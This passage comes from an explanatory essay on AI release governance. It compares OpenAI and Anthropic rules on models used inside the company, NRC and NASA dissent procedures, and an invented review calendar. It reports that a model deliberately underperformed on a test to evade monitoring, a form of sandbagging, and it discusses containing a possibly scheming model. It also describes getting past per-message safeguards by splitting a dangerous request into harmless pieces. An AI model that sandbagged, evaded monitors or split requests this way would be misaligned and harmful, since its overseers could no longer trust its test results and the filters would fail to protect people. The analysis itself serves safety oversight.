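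The public record of these pauses does not include an objection from any individual. OpenAI mentions "expert assessments" of Astra but doesn't identify the experts or describe any disagreement among them. Its announcements in August and September do not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. According to Axios, OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton told a conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", but he was describing a decision the company had already made.

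Several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios does not connect any departure to an objection about Astra. It quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, arguing that more researchers would have left without the pause. This is an outsider's opinion, but if he is right, staff may have influenced the decision without anyone formally objecting.

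Companies rarely publish their internal arguments, so someone may well have pressed for each pause, and someone else may have resisted. The three pauses are evidence that OpenAI will stop work when it sees a model misbehave or cross a threshold. They can't show whether it would stop because an employee was worried but had no incident or test result to point to.

### What the rules require before staff use a model

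Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules about models that are still inside the company, but they work differently.

| Rule | Which internal models it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in any category | Models in development, whether or not it plans to release them | Have adequate safeguards during development, and halt further work until it has specified them |
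| OpenAI, High for cyberattacks | Models in large-scale internal use | Have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself |
| OpenAI, High for AI self-improvement | Models in development | Have strong security controls |
| Anthropic | Models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that this is so |

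OpenAI may therefore have to stop, while Anthropic has to publish. Suppose the company's engineers start using Heron on 10 June, and on 1 July the company decides that Heron is riskier than any model it has publicly discussed. Under Anthropic's rule, the company would have 30 days to publish, until 31 July, when the engineers would have been using Heron for 51 days. An official like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse approval in June, but the 30-day rule doesn't require anyone to wait before using the model.

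Anthropic does promise to delay development in one situation. It must have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold. But the condition about competitors will be hard to meet while OpenAI is automating its own research, and Anthropic would decide whether it had been met.

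OpenAI's rules are stricter for higher levels of capability than for lower ones. Its framework rates a model High for AI self-improvement if using it is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching High in this category alone requires only security controls, which would do more to prevent theft of the model than to prevent the model from sabotaging research. An analysis posted online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objected that OpenAI had not specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

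Both sets of rules take effect when the company itself finds that a model is dangerous enough. An employee who wants them to apply should therefore press the company to make that finding in writing and date it. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company may withhold highly sensitive details. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

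OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its framework. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. This is close to what Stix and colleagues had asked for, but the overview doesn't specify who can waive the check. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. A model that was really scheming might therefore pass the check, so OpenAI would still need to contain and monitor it afterwards.

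Since August, OpenAI has also had a rule for pausing when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that the shuttle would fail.

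OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases during training, released on 28 September, make the most direct provision for dissent. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team completes a safety case. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

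On paper, a dissent report is a much stronger challenge than a request for comments, because it comes before the next stage of training and the team can't ignore it. Its writer is an assigned critic, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that assigned critics are less persuasive than real dissenters. But the writer gives an independent estimate and is free to conclude that the risk is low, which makes the job more like that of Anthropic's stress-testing team than that of a devil's advocate. The writer has no veto, however, and everyone who has one works for the company. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September and expected to revise them, so there is no public record yet of a dissent report that stopped a run.

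Heron's developer could run a much smaller version of the review in June. It can't judge how well Heron will refuse dangerous requests from customers until September, because nobody has built those safeguards yet. But it can find out within a few days whether Heron can get out of its isolated copy of the repository, and whether anyone would notice in time to switch it off. The security engineer could write the objections, and the head of engineering could answer them before 20 people, rather than the whole department, got access. The company would repeat the check whenever it widened that access or trained Heron further. If the engineer's concerns proved unfounded, the department would have gone without a useful tool for a week.

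## How can several points of challenge be combined so that objections are answered?

OpenAI's training guidelines require a team to respond to a dissent report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had similar rules for its own staff for about twenty years. NRC employees can formally object in two ways. They can refuse to sign a document that colleagues are still drafting (a non-concurrence) or contest a position the agency has already adopted (a differing professional opinion).

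### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

Several people usually have to sign an NRC document before it goes out. An NRC directive (2020) explains what happens when one of them refuses.

The employee normally has to raise the problem informally first. If that fails, the employee fills in a form giving the reasons for the objection, its likely effect on the agency's work, and some alternatives. A programme manager checks that the employee is eligible, and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter quickly. The employee's supervisor must also read and sign the form.

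A senior executive, normally the one above the person signing the document, then takes charge and chooses a coordinator. The coordinator summarizes the objection, and the employee corrects the summary until they both agree on it. This makes it harder for the agency to replace the employee's question with an easier one. If the employee has requested a written answer, the coordinator records what the agency changed, or why it changed nothing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The draft then circulates again with the form attached, and colleagues who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.

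The agency can issue the document only after the senior executive has signed the form. In rare cases a manager may issue it sooner, but must coordinate with the head of the office that runs the process. One employee can therefore delay a document until someone has considered the objection, but can't block it permanently. If the document is going to the NRC's commissioners, the form goes with it. In one paper on plant inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence while writing it.

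An employee who doesn't want a dispute can ask to be removed from the list of signatories. The supervisor must tell the person signing the document about the disagreement, but nobody has to answer the employee.

### Contesting a settled position

A differing professional opinion takes much longer. In its 2023 directive, the NRC (2023) set a target for each step.

| Step | Target (business days) |
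|---|---|
| Check that the objection qualifies | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Choose a panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list that the objector can supply. Its chair usually comes from another office, and as far as possible the panel excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position. But its report is only advisory, and the head of the office that took the position normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing.

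An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's most senior staff official, who aims to answer within another 77 business days. If everyone met these targets but used all the time allowed, the whole process would take 227 business days, or nearly eleven months.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both routes. He argued that the plant no longer met the terms of its licence after geologists found a new earthquake fault nearby. He refused to sign a document in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. The NRC rejected his position and, in September 2014, his appeal. Peck got a detailed written answer, but the reactors kept running throughout the process.

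### What happened to the people who objected

Few people use either process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in the ten years from 2004. Of these, 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn by its author. These figures do not show how often the objector won. *Stifling Dissent*, the watchdog POGO's comparison of federal agencies' dissent channels, found few public examples of a channel leading to a policy change. Successes may be less visible than failures, though, because an agency that fixes a draft has nothing to announce.

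Many of the NRC's objectors felt that speaking up had harmed them at work. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Three quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work, and a quarter thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

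The survey covered a small group and recorded what people believed had happened to them. An earlier audit by the agency's inspector general confirmed that several objectors received lower ratings in the period right after they objected, but it could not show that the objections were the cause. These details come from an internal study of reprisals in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). According to Utility Dive, the study's author had managed both dissent programmes.

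The same study found more favourable views across the whole workforce. In 2015, 77 per cent of staff thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, compared with 45 per cent in 1998. About 15 per cent said they would not use the formal processes, and most of those people feared the consequences. The study could find only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but it suggested that employees might not trust anyone enough to report it. The NRC had forbidden reprisals for years but had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against people who had raised safety concerns. An AI company that promises not to retaliate should therefore also name someone outside the objector's chain of command to investigate complaints.

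### Can a regulator answer faster?

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 complaints about the two NRC processes. Objectors mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who had to decide mostly complained about the time they took. Harrison proposed matching the effort to the importance of the issue, so that a repeated or minor objection would not need a full panel. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) later made a similar recommendation.

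The NRC adopted shorter targets for handling objections in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days.

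Two cases are too few to show whether the answers are as good as before, and the reform came from political pressure to license reactors faster. But a fast process suits an AI company. If the company has ten weeks, or 50 working days, between the first tests and the launch, an objection that took 59 days to resolve would take longer than the whole schedule.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA has a procedure for passing a disagreement up to someone with the power to settle it. The procedure grew out of the findings of the Columbia investigation, according to NASA (2013). A briefing, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, sets three conditions for a formal dissent. The objection must rest on sound reasoning, the objector must think it important enough for higher managers to review, and the objector must specifically ask them to record and resolve it. Someone who would have chosen differently but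 "can live with it" does not have a formal dissent.

The two sides write up the facts they agree on, where they differ, and what each recommends. They then give this account to the next level of management, which must tell the objector what it decides. As NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* points out, even a failed attempt at agreement gives the managers a clearer question to settle.

An objector who is still unsatisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the head of the agency. NASA (2023) makes its technical authorities responsible for guiding a dissent through these levels. These authorities are specialists in engineering, safety and health who report through a separate chain of command from the people running a mission. If a safety specialist disagrees with a mission manager, the dispute rises a level in both chains at once, so the manager's boss cannot settle it alone. If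 someone had insisted on a formal dissent under this rule, Mulloy could not have kept the O-ring objection at his own level.

NASA's leadership can still overrule an objector. In June 2006, the agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank again. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, heard their case and decided to launch, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections on the launch paperwork but did not appeal, because they accepted that the main danger was to the shuttle and not the crew. Discovery flew safely in July. That does not show Griffin was right about the odds, but he had answered the objection and had a plan in case the objectors were right.

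### Why people don't speak up

Formal procedures help only if someone starts them. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. In the 1990s Edmondson compared hospital units and expected the better-run units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Those units reported more, apparently because their nurses felt freer to admit them. A release team that never objects may be hiding its doubts, so a company shouldn't score teams by their number of objections.

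Edmondson and James Detert later interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company, and about half said they did not feel safe speaking up. In a 2011 paper they described unwritten rules that people seem to carry from job to job. These include having solid data or a solution before you raise a problem, not going over your boss's head, and not embarrassing your boss in public. The rule about data would have silenced the OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. The rule against going over your boss's head discourages the step that NASA's procedure depends on.

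Managers' behaviour seems to affect whether staff speak up. In a survey of more than 3,000 employees of a restaurant chain, Detert and Ethan Burris found that people spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas. Causation could run partly the other way, since managers may be more welcoming to staff who make useful suggestions. In other work, Detert and colleagues found that people kept quiet more often because they expected nothing to happen than because they feared punishment. Protection from retaliation does little for people who expect nothing to happen, but a guaranteed answer might encourage them.

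### Protection for AI company staff

AI companies have sometimes discouraged criticism through contracts. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the terms. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. It later promised in its safety policy that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

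Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

California's SB 53 provides part of this. Large developers must let covered employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, send the person who made the report monthly updates, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. The monthly updates are especially useful because they give an anonymous objector some sign that the company is looking into the problem. The law also bans retaliation against those who take a qualifying concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager.

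But this part of the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Heron's testers would probably qualify, while the support engineer who noticed the payment systems might not. The danger must also be catastrophic, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people, or the developer must have broken the Act. A tester who thinks a model has become too flattering would have to rely on the company's own policy. The European Union's whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act. They require organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is probably too slow to affect the launch, though quick enough to protect someone's job.

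Anonymity also makes an objection harder to investigate. If only two people ran a test, a detailed complaint about it reveals who wrote it, and a vague one is easy to dismiss. The NRC lets a manager submit a differing professional opinion on behalf of someone who wants to stay anonymous. This is better than an anonymous note because the manager can relay questions and answers.

### The case against more reviewers

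Adding reviewers may not always make a release safer. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways in which adding guards can reduce security. An extra guard might be a thief. Guards may each do less because they expect the others to notice trouble. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. The argument that Challenger's backup O-ring would seal if the first one failed may be an example of this last effect.

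In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. Members of a release committee are less confused than students in an emergency, but each could just as easily assume that someone else has read the appendix.

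Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of serious flaws. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would together catch 84 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 35 per cent, together they catch about 58 per cent, slightly fewer than the single reviewer. Adding the second reviewer reduces the number of flaws caught only if both reviewers' rates fall below about 37 per cent. That would be a large drop from 60 per cent, so the calculation supports dividing the work clearly rather than relying on one person.

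Delays and false alarms also add up. If each of five reviews has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a launch, at least one of them will do so about 23 per cent of the time.

### A ten-week calendar

Suppose Heron's developer is preparing a successor, Heron 2. The company has finished pre-training, staff can use the model only in a restricted setting, and launch is 50 working days away. The following calendar is invented but borrows from the NRC and NASA.

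| Working days | Step | Owner | Output | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Pre-mortem, before anyone designs the tests | Head of safety | A list of possible failures | Head of testing, by day 5, with a test, a fix, a stopping condition or a reason for doing nothing |
| 6–30 | Embedded challenge, with access to raw results | Challenger, who reports to the board's safety committee | A running log of objections | Head of testing, within three days of each objection |
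| 31–35 | Written dissent on the draft risk report | Any employee who has seen the evidence | Signed or anonymous objections | Chair of the release committee, by day 38 |
| 23–42 | Outside review | Lead outside reviewer | A written opinion and any unresolved objections | Chief executive, with the decision on day 45 |
| 40–44 | Rollback conditions | Head of operations | A list of triggers and a rehearsed return to the old model | Chief executive, who approves or changes them on day 45 |

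The committee makes its recommendation on day 39, after the chair has replied to the dissents. The outside reviewers start before the draft report exists, so they have 20 working days and can ask for another test while the team still has time to run it. They should write down their first impressions before reading anyone else's objections, to avoid simply agreeing with the challenger. The four days between the decision and the launch allow time for a small repair or an appeal.

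These steps are connected by a rule that the company's systems will not switch Heron 2 on for customers until the person named in the table has replied in writing to every formal objection. The reply can be a refusal, but it must give reasons. As at the NRC, the objector and the person replying first agree on what the objection is. If the objector rejects the answer, both sides put their case on one page, which goes to the next level up within two days. The last appeal is to the board's safety committee, which can stop the launch.

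Someone could abuse this rule by filing dozens of objections on day 44. The company could therefore use NASA's three conditions to separate formal dissents from ordinary comments and decline to reopen an objection without new evidence. A late objection with new evidence would still need an answer, even if that delayed the launch.

Each person in the calendar has a different question to answer, which should reduce the temptation to leave the work to someone else. The challenger asks whether the tests measure the right thing, and the outside reviewers ask whether the report follows from the results. The total is 87 working days if the pre-mortem takes eight people half a day each, the challenger works 25 days, two outside reviewers work 20 days each, four people spend two days each on the rollback drill, and 20 objections take half a day each to answer. That is about four months of one person's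 time, on a project that probably employs hundreds of people.

### One objection from start to finish

At the pre-mortem, a tester writes, "Someone asked for it in fifty harmless pieces." The company's filters check one message at a time, so a person could get past them by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. By day 5, the head of testing has agreed to try this with 40 dangerous tasks and set a stopping condition that requires the safeguards to block at least 36 of them.

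On day 14, the safeguards stop 22 of the test tasks. Engineers add a monitor that reads everything an account has asked, and on day 22 the safeguards stop 37. The challenger then reads the raw logs and sees that every attempt came from a single account, although an attacker could open several. The challenger logs an objection, and within three days the head of testing reruns the tasks with the questions spread over three accounts. This time the safeguards stop 24. Engineers start linking accounts that share payment details, which raises the figure to 31 by day 30.

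The draft risk report describes the safeguards as stopping "most" split requests. The tester who wrote the original card files a dissent, asking the company to delay the launch until the safeguards stop 36 of them. The tester and the committee's chair agree that the company promised 36, has reached 31, and needs another three weeks for a better fix. The chair replies that the company could launch on time to business customers whose identity it has checked, since they would find it hard to open unconnected accounts. The tester answers that a customer's employee could still split the work with friends, so the disagreement goes to the chief executive.

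Meanwhile, the outside reviewers write 20 tasks of their own. The safeguards stop 13 of them, or 65 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of the company's tasks. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the company's result was too pessimistic. The reviewers would accept a limited launch if the company treated all accounts at one business as a single account.

On day 45, the chief executive approves a launch to 300 vetted businesses on those terms. Nobody else gets access until the safeguards stop at least 36 of 40 new tasks. The tester receives a written explanation, then appeals to the board's safety committee, which upholds the decision. The company also adopts a rollback condition. If staff confirm that even one customer has obtained dangerous instructions in this way, the manager on duty must return everyone to the old model within an hour, without asking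 permission.

The tester could fairly complain that the company broke its own stopping condition. It did so openly, for a small group, and after hearing the case against it. But if a company makes such an exception at every launch, the condition no longer really limits it, so the safety committee should count the exceptions. Even so, the objection changed who could use Heron 2 and what would make the company withdraw it. Without the figure of 36, the chair could have argued that 31 out of 40 was good enough.

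### Minor updates and downloadable weights

The full calendar would be excessive for a minor update to a hosted model, such as a change to the tone of its answers, so the company could take five working days instead. On the first day, the update's owner spends an hour checking the old pre-mortem list for anything the change might affect. A colleague from another team then has two days to compare the old and new versions and talk to the new one at length. On the fourth day, the owner replies to any objections, and the head of safety decides whether to go ahead. The company keeps the old version ready and releases the update to a small share of users first.

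The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can be wrong about which updates are minor. The colleague should be able to challenge the "minor" label as well as the update itself, and send the model back for longer testing if its behaviour has changed in ways nobody can explain. Outside reviewers could examine a few randomly chosen updates each year to check that the company isn't using the short route to avoid outside review.

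Once the company publishes a model's weights, it can't rely on returning to the old model. It could put Heron 2 through the ten-week calendar as a hosted model, keep it hosted for another eight weeks, and then decide separately whether to publish the weights. During those eight weeks, the challenger would try to remove the safeguards by retraining a copy, and the outside reviewers would repeat the attempt with their own methods. Employees could file dissents again, now with evidence from real customers.

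The tester's objection would have a different result here. Anyone who downloads Heron 2 can run it without the monitor, so it no longer matters whether the monitor stops 31 tasks or 36. The company would have to show that the model itself can't give useful help with those tasks, even after someone retrains it. If the tester and the chief executive still disagreed, the company should keep the weights private until both the board's safety committee and the lead outside reviewer approved their release.
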